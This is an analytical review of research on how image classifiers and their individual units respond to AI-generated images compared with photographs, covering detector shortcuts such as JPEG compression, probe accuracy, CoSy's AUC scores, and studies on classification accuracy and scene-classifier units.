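Peng and colleagues classify albedo as a mid-level cue, but an albedo map can keep the fine pattern of a surface, so some of its high score may come from texture. Captions are the clearest evidence of differences in content, because the classifier received only words. HiDream tended to add windows and brick to backgrounds. Qwen-Image tended to produce dark, green settings, and its main objects were larger than those of the other models. FLUX.2's backgrounds were often warm in tone, while HunyuanImage's were sunlit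 and its images had a wider field of view.

These tendencies create content mismatches that can't be identified from the prompt, so switching generators could change a unit's activation even if the unit doesn't respond to any trace of generation.

Classifiers could also tell generated images from photographs when the images were severely damaged. For each kind of damage, Peng and colleagues trained and tested a new ResNet-50 on images damaged in that way.

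| Change to every image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Blur with a radius of 8 pixels | 100.0 |
| Noise with a blending weight of 0.8 | 98.0 |
| Shrinking to 8 by 8 pixels | 99.2 |
| Shrinking to 2 by 2 pixels | 84.7 |
| Shuffling patches of 32 by 32 pixels | 99.4 |
| Shuffling patches of 8 by 8 pixels | 92.5 |

A 2-by-2 image holds four colours, one per quarter, which is too few to preserve the generator fingerprints that forensic analysts extract. The classifier must be using typical colours and their rough arrangement. A classifier retrained on damaged images can switch to whatever cues remain, so high accuracy after damage doesn't mean that the subtle traces are robust.

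Peng and colleagues also ran 10,000 ImageNet photographs through the trained classifiers to see which generator's images the photographs most resembled. The classifier for full images gave FLUX.2 an average probability of 89%. The one for all 225 handcrafted statistics gave HiDream 47% and FLUX.2 42%. With the classifier for object outlines, HunyuanImage came slightly ahead of the other generators, at 30%.

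These percentages are weak evidence of how realistic the generators are. The classifiers had no option for "photograph", so they divided the probability among four wrong answers. A classifier trained without HiDream's images assigned 93% of them to FLUX.2, so a high score for FLUX.2 can mean only that the right answer was missing. The files also differed, because the researchers resized the photographs to 1,024 pixels a side and saved them as JPEGs, while the generated images were lossless PNGs at their original size.

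### Compression and image size as shortcuts

A difference in file format can make a detector look much better than it is. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (*Fake or JPEG?*, 2024) examined GenImage, a large collection that pairs ImageNet photographs with images from eight generators. Its photographs are JPEGs, mostly saved at quality 96, and its generated images are PNGs. Grommelt and colleagues found the same difference in format in other common datasets, including the bedroom images that Ricker and colleagues used to compare spectra. A classifier trained on such data can do well by learning to recognise JPEG compression.

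When Grommelt and colleagues compressed GenImage's generated images, detectors began to mistake them for photographs. Compression might have made the images look like the dataset's JPEG photographs, or it might have destroyed the traces of generation. To find out which, they took photographs of faces that had never been JPEG-compressed, compressed them by increasing amounts, and tested them on a detector trained on photographs and Midjourney images.

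| Format of the face photographs | Correctly recognised as photographs (%) |
|---|---|
| PNG, uncompressed | 80.45 |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100.00 |

JPEG compression too light for most people to notice eliminated most of the detector's errors on photographs saved as PNG files. Photographs contain no traces of generation for compression to destroy, so the detector must have treated JPEG marks as a sign of a real photograph.

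Image size gives detectors another shortcut. ImageNet photographs are often around 450 pixels a side, while the generators in GenImage produce squares of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels. After all the images are resized to 224 pixels, the amount of smoothing still indicates their original size. Grommelt and colleagues tested this with detectors trained on data without the compression difference. A detector for BigGAN, which makes 128-pixel images, recognised most photographs as real but did worse on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

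Removing both shortcuts from the training data raised the average accuracy of ResNet-50 and Swin-T, another classifier, by more than 11 percentage points when Grommelt and colleagues tested them across generators. So detectors can learn real traces of generation, but may not use them if an easier cue is available.

*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) controls for JPEG compression by reporting results separately for datasets with compressed and uncompressed photographs. In the uncompressed group, the detector can't benefit from a difference in JPEG compression between photographs and generated images.

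A stricter design would use an aligned dataset, which pairs each photograph with a copy that an autoencoder has encoded and decoded. If both versions were saved in the same format and size, a detector could learn only the differences that the autoencoder introduced.

Peng and colleagues passed the images from all four generators through one shared autoencoder, then retrained their classifier. Accuracy remained at 100% whether the autoencoder came from Stable Diffusion or Qwen-Image. The shared processing evidently doesn't erase the differences between the generators, which is expected because layout and colour alone reveal so much. The test included no photographs, so it doesn't measure how much a decoder contributes to the difference between real and generated images.

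You et al. don't describe matching the compression history of their photographs and generated images, so the same doubt applies to their accuracies. But compression is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because their classifier still did well when given only waves of 10 to 30 cycles across the image. A photograph 400 pixels wide has 50 JPEG blocks across its width, so the main wave of the block grid has 50 cycles, which is outside that range.

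### Whether a detectable difference reaches a unit

A detector trained from scratch learns its own units for recognising generated images. Its accuracy shows that the pixels contain information about origin, but a network trained only to name objects may discard that information in its early layers. A better test of whether such a network retains the information is to leave it unchanged and train only a linear classifier, or probe, on its activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold.

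Existing networks keep some information about whether an image was generated, though less than a detector can find. On images from U-ViT-H/2, probes on two networks trained without labels, MAE and MoCo v3, reached 92% and 77%, compared with nearly 100% for a ResNet-50 trained for the task (You et al.). In a four-way test by Peng et al., probes on the image encoders DINOv2 and CLIP reached 89% and 91%.

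In *Exploring real–synthetic boundaries in diffusion latent space*, Bonechi, Andreini and Corradini (2026) trained probes on the internal activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoising network to tell photographs from generated images. The photographs came from two standard collections, and the generated images came from DALL-E 3, Midjourney and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Combining two layers from the second half of the network gave 99.3% accuracy on individual objects. Probes trained on whole-image features from other networks reached 97.6% for CLIP and 93.5% for ResNet-50.

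The ResNet-50 result is compatible with very different behaviour in its units. Suppose the probe used the 2,048 averaged channels of the last hidden layer, and that the channels vary independently along bell curves. If generated images shift each channel by δ standard deviations, the best weighted sum separates the groups by δ√2048, or about 45δ, standard deviations. The probe's accuracy is then

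Φ(45δ / 2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An accuracy of 93.5% requires a separation of about 3 standard deviations. The result could come from either of these extremes:

| Shift caused by generated images | Probe accuracy | How often a generated image activates a shifted channel more than a photograph does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 standard deviations in all 2,048 channels | 93.5% | 52% of the time |
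| 3 standard deviations in one channel, none in the rest | 93.5% | 98% of the time |

In the first case, no channel's label would be in doubt. In the second, one channel would be nearly useless for tests with generated images, and the other 2,047 would be unaffected. Real channels are correlated, so the exact numbers would differ, but a probe's accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

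Bonechi and colleagues found that a probe can accurately tell real objects from generated ones even when the two differ little in the network's activation space. They measured the distances between objects in that space, comparing pairs of real objects, pairs of generated ones and mixed pairs. In the layer where a single-layer probe was most accurate, at 98.3%, the type of pair explained only about 5% of the variation in distance. Even in the layer with the largest effect, it explained less than 12%.

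The direction that separates the groups also depends on the generator. A probe trained on Stable Diffusion's images scored 99% on new images from Stable Diffusion but only 53% on Midjourney's or DALL-E 3's. Across all combinations, probes scored 53% to 66% on generators they weren't trained on. A method that compares each image with its nearest neighbours scored 77% to 88%, so the generators do have something in common, but an offset measured with one generator doesn't predict the offset with another.

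The poor transfer between Stable Diffusion and Midjourney images suggests that the probe in this study did not rely only on compression differences. Both sets came from GenImage, where generated images are PNGs, so a probe that detected missing JPEG marks should have worked on both. Differences in content are harder to rule out, because many of the photographs show busy scenes, while GenImage's prompts ask for a photo of a single class.

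In another test, the probe separated edited regions of an image from untouched regions of the same image with 97.7% accuracy. Both regions belong to one file, so file format is unlikely to explain the result, but the type of object might, since people may edit some types more than others. The result is a reason for caution about tests like LINE's, in which the generator edits part of a photograph and leaves the rest.

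Information in one layer may have no effect on a particular unit in the next. Suppose a layer has two units, and generated images raise the second by 1 while leaving the first unchanged. A probe can detect the change from the second unit, but a unit in the next layer that takes input only from the first will respond as it does to photographs. With more units, the change in a later unit's input is v·Δ, where v holds its incoming weights and Δ is the shift caused by the generated image. This change is zero whenever the positive and negative contributions cancel.

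In *The Deepfake Detective*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) tried to locate the individual features a detector uses. They adapted the image encoder of a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, to tell real faces from fakes. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a layer's activations as features, most of which are inactive for any one image. To see what the features responded to, they added increasing amounts of warping, blur, uneven lighting or mismatched colour to face images.

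Only a few hundred of the 16,384 features had an absolute correlation above 0.5 with the strength of these defects, and more than 80% had one below 0.2. Increasing the activation of selected features improved the detector's accuracy, evidence that its output depends on them. Real faces with added defects also activated the units that responded to fakes. Such a unit responds to blur or warping in any image, including a badly focused photograph.

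The evidence is thin. Sahoo and Junkin used 500 face images, don't name the generator behind the fakes, and say they fine-tuned the model "lightly, if at all". The added defects resemble clumsy face swaps, so the features they found may have little to do with the traces of a diffusion model. Adapting a network to detect fakes also favors such features in a way that training an ordinary classifier does not.

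A classifier's ability to tell generated images from photographs doesn't show that a given vision unit responds differently to them. But if even the best possible classifier couldn't separate the two sets, no unit could respond differently to them overall, because that unit could itself serve as a detector. One classifier's failure doesn't show that the sets are inseparable, since another classifier may succeed. You et al. trained classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10 and got only 53% to 57% accuracy. Classifiers that started from networks already trained on ImageNet reached 89% to nearly 100% on the same images.

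## Output units of ImageNet classifiers

An ImageNet classifier ends in 1,000 output units, one for each class, and it predicts the class whose unit has the highest activation. These units are the easiest place to compare generated images with photographs, because each one is already labeled with the class it represents, such as "coffee mug."

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, compared units' responses to generated images and natural photographs to check their own method. CoSy, the benchmark on which Zaigrajew and colleagues graded LINE's labels, generates images from a proposed description of a unit and measures whether the unit responds to them more strongly than to ordinary photographs. If units responded strongly to any generated image, every description would score well.

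### Photographs and generated images of the same class

Kopf and colleagues tested four models trained on ImageNet: ResNet18, DenseNet161, GoogLeNet and ViT-B/16. For each model, they picked 50 classes at random and generated 50 images per class with Stable Diffusion XL, using the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the class name. They ran the generated images, along with photographs of the same classes, through the model and recorded the activation of each class's output unit on images of that class.

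In all four models, the median activation was slightly higher for generated images than for photographs. The difference varied between classes, and zero lay within one standard deviation. For unit 504 in ResNet18, the "coffee mug" unit, the activations on photographed and generated mugs overlapped heavily but were slightly higher for the generated mugs. Kopf and colleagues conclude that the models respond similarly to both kinds of image.

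The standard deviation here measures how much the classes differ from one another, so it is a lenient test of the average. With 50 classes, the standard error of the average is about a seventh of the standard deviation. An average shift of half a standard deviation would therefore pass the test, even though it would be 3.5 standard errors from zero, too far to attribute to chance. The spread does suggest that the difference changes sign across classes. If the differences follow a bell curve, photographs excited the unit more than generated images did in at least one class in six.

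The content of the generated images may explain their slightly higher median. A close-up fills the frame with the mug, while an ImageNet photograph may show it on a crowded desk. Kopf and colleagues chose the close-up prompt from five candidates because its images were the most similar to photographs according to CLIP, but its average cosine similarity of 0.72 was only slightly higher than the 0.71 of the plainer "photo of" prompt. The close-up prompt also raised the similarity among images of a class from 0.84 to 0.89. Clear, similar views could excite a class's unit more than a mixed set of photographs does, even if the generator left no traces.

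### AUC and the standardised mean difference

To evaluate a description, CoSy uses control photographs of every class the model was trained to recognise, usually ImageNet's validation set. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the unit's activations on the controls and b₁, …, bₘ its activations on the generated images. CoSy calculates two scores.

AUC = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[aᵢ < bⱼ]

The term 1[aᵢ < bⱼ] equals 1 if the generated image activates the unit more than the control does, and 0 otherwise, so the AUC is the share of all pairs in which the generated image produces the higher activation.

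The second score is the standardised mean difference introduced earlier, which is the gap between the two mean activations divided by the standard deviation of the controls. Kopf and colleagues call it MAD, for mean activation difference.

The AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so one extreme value can't distort it. It also can't exceed 1 however strongly the unit responds, whereas the standardised mean difference has no upper limit. The AUC formula counts ties as zero. This barely affects output units, which almost never tie, but it lowers the AUC for features that are often exactly zero. If a feature is zero on 80% of the images in each set and has the same distribution on the rest, the formula gives 0.18 instead of 0.5. Counting each tie as one half corrects this.

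An offset doesn't cancel when the concept images are generated and the controls are photographs. To see how much it raises the two scores, suppose a unit's activations on the controls are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that the description is irrelevant, so photographs matching it would produce the same distribution, and that generated images add an offset b.

1. A control activation A has mean 0 and variance 1, and a generated-image activation B has mean b and variance 1.
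2. The difference B − A is also normal. Its mean is b, and its variance is 2 because the variances add.
3. The AUC is the probability that B − A is above zero, which is Φ(b/√2), with Φ defined as before.

The standardised mean difference is simply b.

| Offset, in standard deviations of the controls | AUC with no concept effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
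| 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.92 |

An irrelevant description looks like a weak but real match at an offset of 0.5, where its AUC is 0.64, and like an excellent match at an offset of 2.

Correct descriptions don't help to detect an offset. If the concept raises the activation by d and the offset is b, the AUC is Φ((d + b)/√2). When Kopf and colleagues gave output units their true labels, the standardised mean difference averaged between 6.5 and 13.1, depending on the model, and the AUC was 0.98 or 0.99. With d that large, the AUC is close to 1 whether b is 0 or 0.5. The same ceiling limits their stability test, in which they generated images of six classes with ten random seeds each. The average AUC stayed between 0.992 and 1.000 for every class, so the test shows that the seed hardly matters, but it could not have detected an offset common to all the images.

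### Random descriptions as a test for an offset

A wrong description is more revealing, because d then averages zero. Kopf and colleagues assigned randomly chosen class names to 50 output units in each model and scored the generated images as before. The table gives means and standard deviations over units. The last column is calculated here by solving the formula for b.

| Model | AUC | Standardised mean difference | Offset implied by the AUC |
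|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.47 ± 0.21 | −0.11 ± 0.79 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.44 ± 0.22 | −0.19 ± 0.73 | −0.21 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.48 ± 0.23 | −0.06 ± 0.78 | −0.07 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.49 ± 0.22 | 0.09 ± 1.10 | −0.04 |

The controls contain roughly equal numbers of photographs from every class. If the concept images were photographs too, the AUC would average 0.5 over random classes, because the concept images and controls would come from the same mixture. An average offset of 0.5 would raise it to about 0.62, a little below 0.64 because random classes differ in how much they excite a unit. The averages in the table each have a standard error of about 0.03, and all are more than four standard errors below 0.62. A large positive offset shared by most output units is therefore very unlikely in these models.

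The averages below 0.5 don't show that generated images lower activations. Kopf and colleagues repeated the test after removing the unit's own class from the controls, and the averages became 0.52, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.52. DenseNet161's average changed most, from 0.44 to 0.52, a difference of less than two standard errors. Removing one class in a thousand from the controls can change an AUC by only about 0.001, so most of that change probably comes from a new random draw of descriptions.

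The standard deviation of about 0.2 leaves more room for doubt. With 50 generated images per description, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.04. Much of the rest must come from what the images show, since even photographs of tabby cats would score high on the "Persian cat" unit and photographs of aircraft carriers would score low. But Kopf and colleagues did not score the same random pairs using photographs, so it is unknown how much of the spread photographs would also produce. If offsets caused all of it, a typical unit in ResNet18 would have an offset of about 0.8 standard deviations, up or down. That could push the AUC of an irrelevant description to 0.71 or 0.29.

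The generated images raised activations slightly in the same-class comparison but had almost no average effect in the random test. Clear, typical pictures of the right object would produce this pattern. An offset shared across classes would have raised activations for random classes too.

### Conflicting accuracy results

Researchers have more often measured whether a classifier labels generated images correctly. Accuracy depends on how different units' activations compare on the same image, while CoSy compares one unit's activations across images. Adding the same offset to all 1,000 output units would change every activation but no predictions. The classifier makes a mistake only when another class's unit has a higher activation than the correct one, which can happen even if the correct unit's activation has risen.

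Published studies disagree on whether classifiers are more or less accurate on generated images than on photographs. *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (Wang, Schmedding and Huber, 2023) found that a classifier trained on photographs did better on generated images than on photographs it had not seen. *Diversity and Diffusion* (Marwood, Baluja and Alon, 2023) found a moderate loss of accuracy, and *How good are deep models in understanding the generated images?* (Borji, 2022) found a larger one. In *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (Stöckl, 2022), the classifier recognised fewer than half the images. Accuracies were lowest on the benchmark in *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024).

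In each row of the table, both figures come from the same classifier. The photographs are ImageNet photographs that it was not trained on.

| Study | Generator | Source of the generated images | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ADM | Class numbers, unfiltered | 57.7 | 71.1 |
| Marwood and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Class names as prompts | 80.8 | 68.5 |
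| Borji | DALL-E 2 and Midjourney | Pictures collected from the web | 85.4 | about 60 |
| Stöckl | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Dictionary definitions as prompts | 88.6 | 41.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues (DenseNet161) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Only images that four other models got wrong | 67.0 | 11.9 |

The third column explains much of the disagreement.

### Easy, typical views

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a tenth of ImageNet, with 128 photographs per class. The classifier scored 99.8% on its training photographs, 71.1% on images generated by the diffusion model ADM and 57.7% on held-out photographs. ADM takes a class number instead of a text prompt, so an ambiguous word could not make it generate the wrong object.

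One possible reason is that ADM was trained on all of ImageNet, including the photographs used to train the classifier. But if ADM had reproduced its training photographs at random, about a tenth of them would have come from the classifier's training set and the rest would have been new. The expected accuracy would then be 0.1 × 99.8 + 0.9 × 57.7, or about 62%, which is nine points lower than the actual figure.

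Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to a shortage of unusual pictures among the generated images, most of which the photograph-trained classifier classified easily. When they trained classifiers on generated images and tested them on photographs, the hardest photographs tended to show rare but plausible things, such as a dog in a red hat. They report the same figure, 71.11%, for ADM and StyleGAN-XL (a GAN), which may be a copying error and needs checking.

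Wang and colleagues' main experiment, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, is weaker evidence. They discarded any generated image on which a separate classifier was less than 80% confident, which removes difficult pictures. For LSGM, a diffusion model that couldn't be told which class to generate, the separate classifier also supplied the labels. The advantage for LSGM's images was small, at 93.5% against 91.8% for test photographs, and it disappeared when they trained the main classifier from scratch.

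Marwood and colleagues made their generated images more varied to see how this affected accuracy. Stable Diffusion's guidance setting controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. They noticed that images made at the default of 7.5 were well lit, saturated and professionally composed. They made one set with guidance lowered to 2.5 and another with a different prompt for every image, adding words such as "ugly", "uncommon" or "overexposed". They measured variety by how far a class's images lie from their average in CLIP's representation.

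| Images | Variety (× 10⁻⁵) | Accuracy of a classifier trained on photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, default guidance | 1.23 | 72.2 |
| Generated, low guidance | 2.05 | 59.2 |
| Generated, varied prompts | 2.49 | 50.9 |
| ImageNet photographs | 2.98 | 80.8 |

Among the generated sets, accuracy falls as variety rises, so the classifier's accuracy on the default images is partly due to their being typical. But the photographs are the most varied set and the classifier does best on them, so variety alone can't explain why the generated images are hard. Low guidance also lets a picture drift from its prompt, and the varied prompts specified occluded and badly exposed objects more often than a photographer would supply them. Traces of generation could also contribute. The experiment can't separate these causes.

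### Wrong content

Before changing the guidance, Marwood and colleagues checked whether Stable Diffusion generated the right objects. Their prompts came from WordNet, the dictionary database that ImageNet's classes are based on. ImageNet's "drake" images show ducks, but Stable Diffusion generated images of the musician Drake. ImageNet's whiskey jugs are clay jars with distinctive labels, which the words "whiskey jug" do not imply.

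They reviewed the 300 classes with the lowest accuracy and clarified 105 prompts where they judged ambiguity to be the only problem. Accuracy over all 1,000 classes rose from 68.5% to 72.2%, so accuracy on the 105 changed classes must have risen by about 35 points on average. Ambiguous prompts therefore account for at least 3.7 of the 12.3 points that separated generated images from photographs. The other 8.6 points are harder to attribute to a cause, because a diffusion model can still produce the wrong breed of dog from a clear prompt.

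Stöckl used WordNet definitions as prompts, which made the correct object much harder to generate because a definition may not name it. The prompt for a dog described a member of the genus Canis that people have domesticated since prehistoric times. He tested ten images for each of 861 ImageNet classes, and the classifier recognised an average of 4.16 per class.

The failures cluster by class. If every image had the same 41.6% chance of being recognised, the number recognised per class would have a standard deviation of about 1.6, but the actual figure was 3.74. The classifier recognised all ten images for 14% of the classes and none for 27%. Buildings averaged 7.2 out of ten and animals 2.7, with 162 of the 376 animal classes never recognised. Stöckl saw obvious mistakes in the pictures of black-footed ferrets and leafhoppers. Wrong content would produce this kind of clustering, because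 a definition that fails to convey the animal would affect every image in its class. Stöckl also counted as failures the black images that Stable Diffusion's safety filter returns, but these made up only 1.8% of his full collection.

Borji collected 1,862 generated images in 17 categories from Twitter and Google, keeping only good-quality images that people could recognise. The best of ten classifiers labelled about 60% correctly, though the scoring was generous, and any type of clock label counted for a picture of a clock. This classifier scored below 40% on kites, turtles, squirrels, sunglasses and helmets, and often confused kites with parachutes, balloons and umbrellas. All the classifiers did very well on pretzels and tractors.

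The 85.4% for photographs is a poor baseline for this collection, because it covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes rather than the same 17 categories. The collection may also be skewed, because people tend to share striking pictures. Borji found that the models often failed on drawings, unusual objects and images without a single main object, and a hand-drawn turtle would probably be hard for them to classify too. He writes that the results can't establish whether the images or the classifiers are at fault, though he was inclined to blame the classifiers after looking at the pictures.

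### Deliberate selection of failures

To build ImageNet-D, Zhang and colleagues combined 113 ImageNet classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate images of every combination, such as a backpack in a wheat field or one made of leather. A CLIP model correctly classified 94% to 96% of the images in this unselected pool, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet photographs.

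Next, Zhang and colleagues kept only the images that four models all misclassified. One of the four was the same CLIP model, so its accuracy on the finished benchmark is zero. The images are also hard for other models. DenseNet161's accuracy fell from 67.0% on ImageNet to 11.9% on ImageNet-D, and ViT-B/16's fell from 72.1% to 12.0%. Filtering with more models made the remaining images harder for models outside the filter, though the effect was smaller beyond four.

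These figures don't measure how classifiers respond to generated images in general, because the same filter applied to photographs would also leave a set on which classifiers do badly. Images that fail to show the named object are a less likely explanation than in Stöckl's study, because human reviewers checked the 4,835 images that remained, although they could accept an object that was merely usable as the named one. ImageNet-D shows that Stable Diffusion can produce images that people accept and many classifiers misread, but not how often it does so.

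CLIP's high score on the unselected pool doesn't show that ImageNet classifiers would do equally well there. Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP model as its text encoder, so another CLIP model may be unusually good at matching Stable Diffusion's images to words. When Marwood and colleagues matched each of their low-guidance images to the nearest class prompt in CLIP's representation, accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 70.1% on photographs. The classifier trained on ImageNet photographs reached only 59.2% on images made the same way.

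### Newer generators

None of these accuracy tests used a generator released in 2025 or 2026. Adamkiewicz and colleagues included recent generators, but in the experiments described earlier they trained their classifiers on the generated images. Those classifiers scored high on new images from the same generator, which they interpret as a sign that the classes are easier to separate in generated images than in photographs.

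The effect doesn't depend simply on release date. Classifiers trained and tested on images from the same generator scored 83.2% for Stable Diffusion XL, 99.2% for its faster Turbo version, and 77.6% for the large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model. If separable classes indicate typical views, a classifier trained on photographs might easily classify many of the newer images. But a classifier trained on generated images can also use cues peculiar to the generator, which one trained on photographs never learned.

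*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing how an existing model behaves. It used 30 ImageNet classes and images from Stable Diffusion and FLUX, but the model was CLIP, so the result isn't direct evidence about ImageNet classifiers either. The paper studied conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels for each image. The method scores how badly each label fits, then uses labelled images to set a threshold so that the set should include the true label 95% of the time.

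When Bashari and colleagues set the threshold using only generated images, the prediction sets contained the true label less than 95% of the time for photographs of some classes. The true label fitted photographs in those classes worse than it fitted generated images. Generated images matched photographs well for lighters but poorly for Siberian huskies. Images from FLUX showed similar trends. A threshold set on generated images may therefore work for one class and fail for another, even with the same model and generator.

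### From output units to hidden units

Training acts directly on output units, penalising a classifier whenever the wrong one is most active, regardless of lighting, grain or camera. But a hidden unit can respond strongly to grain without penalty if later layers cancel the response before it reaches the output.

In ResNet18, each output unit takes a weighted sum of 512 channels in the last hidden layer, so shifts in those channels can cancel, as shown earlier. The same-class check in CoSy measures only their combined effect on one output unit per class. Even if that effect were zero, it would mean only that the 512 weighted shifts sum to zero, and individual channels could still have shifted.

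Suppose two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.5, and generated images raise both by one standard deviation. The output unit doesn't change, but an irrelevant description would get an AUC of about 0.76 for either channel.

Testing all 1,000 output units on the same images would limit how activity in the last hidden layer could differ between generated images and photographs. In ResNet18, perfect agreement in all the output units would normally rule out any average shift in that layer, because it has fewer channels than there are output units. In ResNet50, the layer has 2,048 channels, so at least 1,048 independent patterns of shift would leave every output unit unchanged. Perfect agreement in either network would reveal little about earlier layers, where many different patterns of activity can produce the same activity in the last hidden layer.

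An offset of a given size is also a larger share of a hidden unit's score than of an output unit's, because hidden units match their labels less closely. An output unit in ResNet18 has a standardised mean difference of about 6.5 with its true label, and an offset of 0.5 adds only 8% to that. On the last hidden layer of ViT-B/16, the best of the labelling methods that Kopf and colleagues benchmarked averaged 1.67, so the same offset would amount to 30% of the score.

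Their benchmark provides some indirect evidence on hidden units. One method, MILAN, often produces vague descriptions such as "white areas" or "nothing", which act almost like random ones. In the last hidden layer of an ImageNet ResNet50, MILAN's AUC averaged 0.44, whereas a large positive offset shared by that layer's channels should have raised it well above 0.5. In a ResNet50 trained on scenes, MILAN's AUC averaged 0.65, which either partly correct descriptions or an offset of about half a standard deviation could explain.

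## Hidden units of scene classifiers on paired images

In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) paired each photograph with a generated image of the same kind of scene and compared the activations of 64 hidden units on the two. They conclude that generated images tend to activate the units less, but some of their tests would show a drop even if generation had no effect. Kopf and colleagues, by contrast, had found that generated images produced slightly higher activations in the output units of ImageNet classifiers.

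### Labelled units in a scene classifier

The network is an InceptionV3 trained to sort photographs into five kinds of indoor scene (bathroom, bedroom, dining room, kitchen and living room) and five kinds of outdoor scene (building facade, highway, snowy mountain, skyscraper and street). The photographs come from SUN2012, a collection whose annotators listed the objects in each picture. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) had already used this set-up, with 3,157 photographs for training and validation and 793 for testing. The researchers retrained the network for the comparison with generated images.

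The 64 units make up the network's last hidden layer, and their activations can't fall below zero. The method for labelling them comes from Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*:

1. Run the test photographs through the network and find each unit's highest activation.
2. Collect the photographs that reach at least 80% of that maximum, and those that reach at most 20%.
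3. Use a reasoning program to find the object, or combination of objects, that best separates the two groups. This becomes the unit's label.
4. Search Google Images for the label, and confirm it if at least 80% of the pictures activate the unit.

Sen Sarma and colleagues confirmed labels for 25 of the 64 units, including "toilet", "desk" and "skyscraper". In a further test on Google images, 24 of the 25 responded significantly more to pictures of their own label than to pictures of other labels.

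Dalal and colleagues had noticed a hint that units may respond less reliably to artificial images. Their crosswalk unit responded to 89% of the crosswalk pictures from Google, and most of the pictures they show that failed to activate it are computer-generated. But they show only a few examples, and one of them is mostly sky.

### Two kinds of matching image

Sen Sarma and colleagues made two generated images for each of the 793 photographs.

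Stable Diffusion XL generated the text-guided image from a text prompt alone. The prompt described a realistic photo of the scene's "interior" with natural lighting and sharp focus, then listed the annotated objects. The images were 768 pixels a side.

For the structure-guided image, Stable Diffusion 1.5 started from the photograph, with the object list as a prompt. This method encodes the photograph as a latent, adds noise to it, and then denoises and decodes it. A strength setting controls how much noise is added. The researchers chose a strength of 0.35, at which the usual software runs only about 10 of the 30 denoising steps, so the layout of the photograph largely survives.

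With both methods, the decoder's traces could reach the network. A grid with a period of 8 pixels completes 96 cycles across a 768-pixel image, and InceptionV3's usual 299-pixel input can represent up to 149 cycles. But the generated images also differ from the photographs in content, and neither method separates the effect of content from that of the traces.

### The four hypotheses

A unit counts as activated by an image if its activation is at least 80% of its highest activation on any photograph. Sen Sarma and colleagues tested four hypotheses:

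1. A photograph activates more of the 64 units than its generated partner does.
2. Relevant confirmed units have higher activations on the photograph. The researchers defined relevance in two ways: either the annotators had marked the unit's labelled object in the photograph, or the photograph activated the unit.
3. Among the units that the photograph activates, the generated image activates fewer.
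4. A photograph activates more of the 25 confirmed units than its generated partner does.

For hypotheses 1 and 2, they left out any unit with an activation of exactly zero on either image.

They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference within each pair, discards differences of zero, and ranks the rest by size, ignoring their sign. If W₊ is the sum of the ranks where the photograph scored higher and W₋ the sum where the generated image did, the effect size is

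r = (W₊ − W₋) / (W₊ + W₋).

Differences of 3, −1 and 2, for example, have ranks 3, 1 and 2, so W₊ is 5, W₋ is 1 and r is 0.67. An r of 1 means every difference favours the photograph, and an r of 0 means W₊ and W₋ are equal.

| Hypothesis | Text-guided: pairs favouring the photograph | r | Structure-guided: pairs favouring the photograph | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. More units activated | 60.0% | 0.199 | 68.1% | 0.362 |
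| 2. Higher activation, relevance by annotation | 65.7% | 0.423 | 74.0% | 0.664 |
| 2. Higher activation, relevance by activation | 95.9% | 0.987 | 92.4% | 0.969 |
| 3. Fewer of the photograph's units activated | 100% | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 |
| 4. More confirmed units activated | 64.6% | 0.292 | 70.9% | 0.418 |

The percentages leave out pairs with no difference. All ten p-values are below 0.00001. The researchers also averaged each unit's activation over all the images and called a unit "suppressed" if its average was lower for generated images. Text-guided images suppressed 42 of the 64 units, and structure-guided images suppressed 53.

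### JPEG compression and blur

Lower image quality alone might explain why generated images activate units less. To check this, Sen Sarma and colleagues repeated all the tests, comparing each photograph with a degraded copy of itself. They used JPEG compression at quality 70, a mild blur and a medium blur.

| Image compared with the photograph | Units called suppressed, of 64 | r for hypothesis 1 | Mean drop, relevance by annotation | Mean drop, relevance by activation |
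|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG copy | 12 | −0.164 | −0.07 | 0.41 |
| Mildly blurred copy | 22 | 0.031 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Medium-blurred copy | 37 | 0.212 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Text-guided image | 42 | 0.199 | 0.74 | 2.66 |
| Structure-guided image | 53 | 0.362 | 1.20 | 2.58 |

JPEG compression slightly raised activations on most measures, and mild blur hardly changed them. The results for medium blur, which removes edges and texture, supported all four hypotheses. Sen Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that blur of this strength can imitate the effect of generated images, but they cite the smaller p-values for generation as evidence that its effect is stronger.

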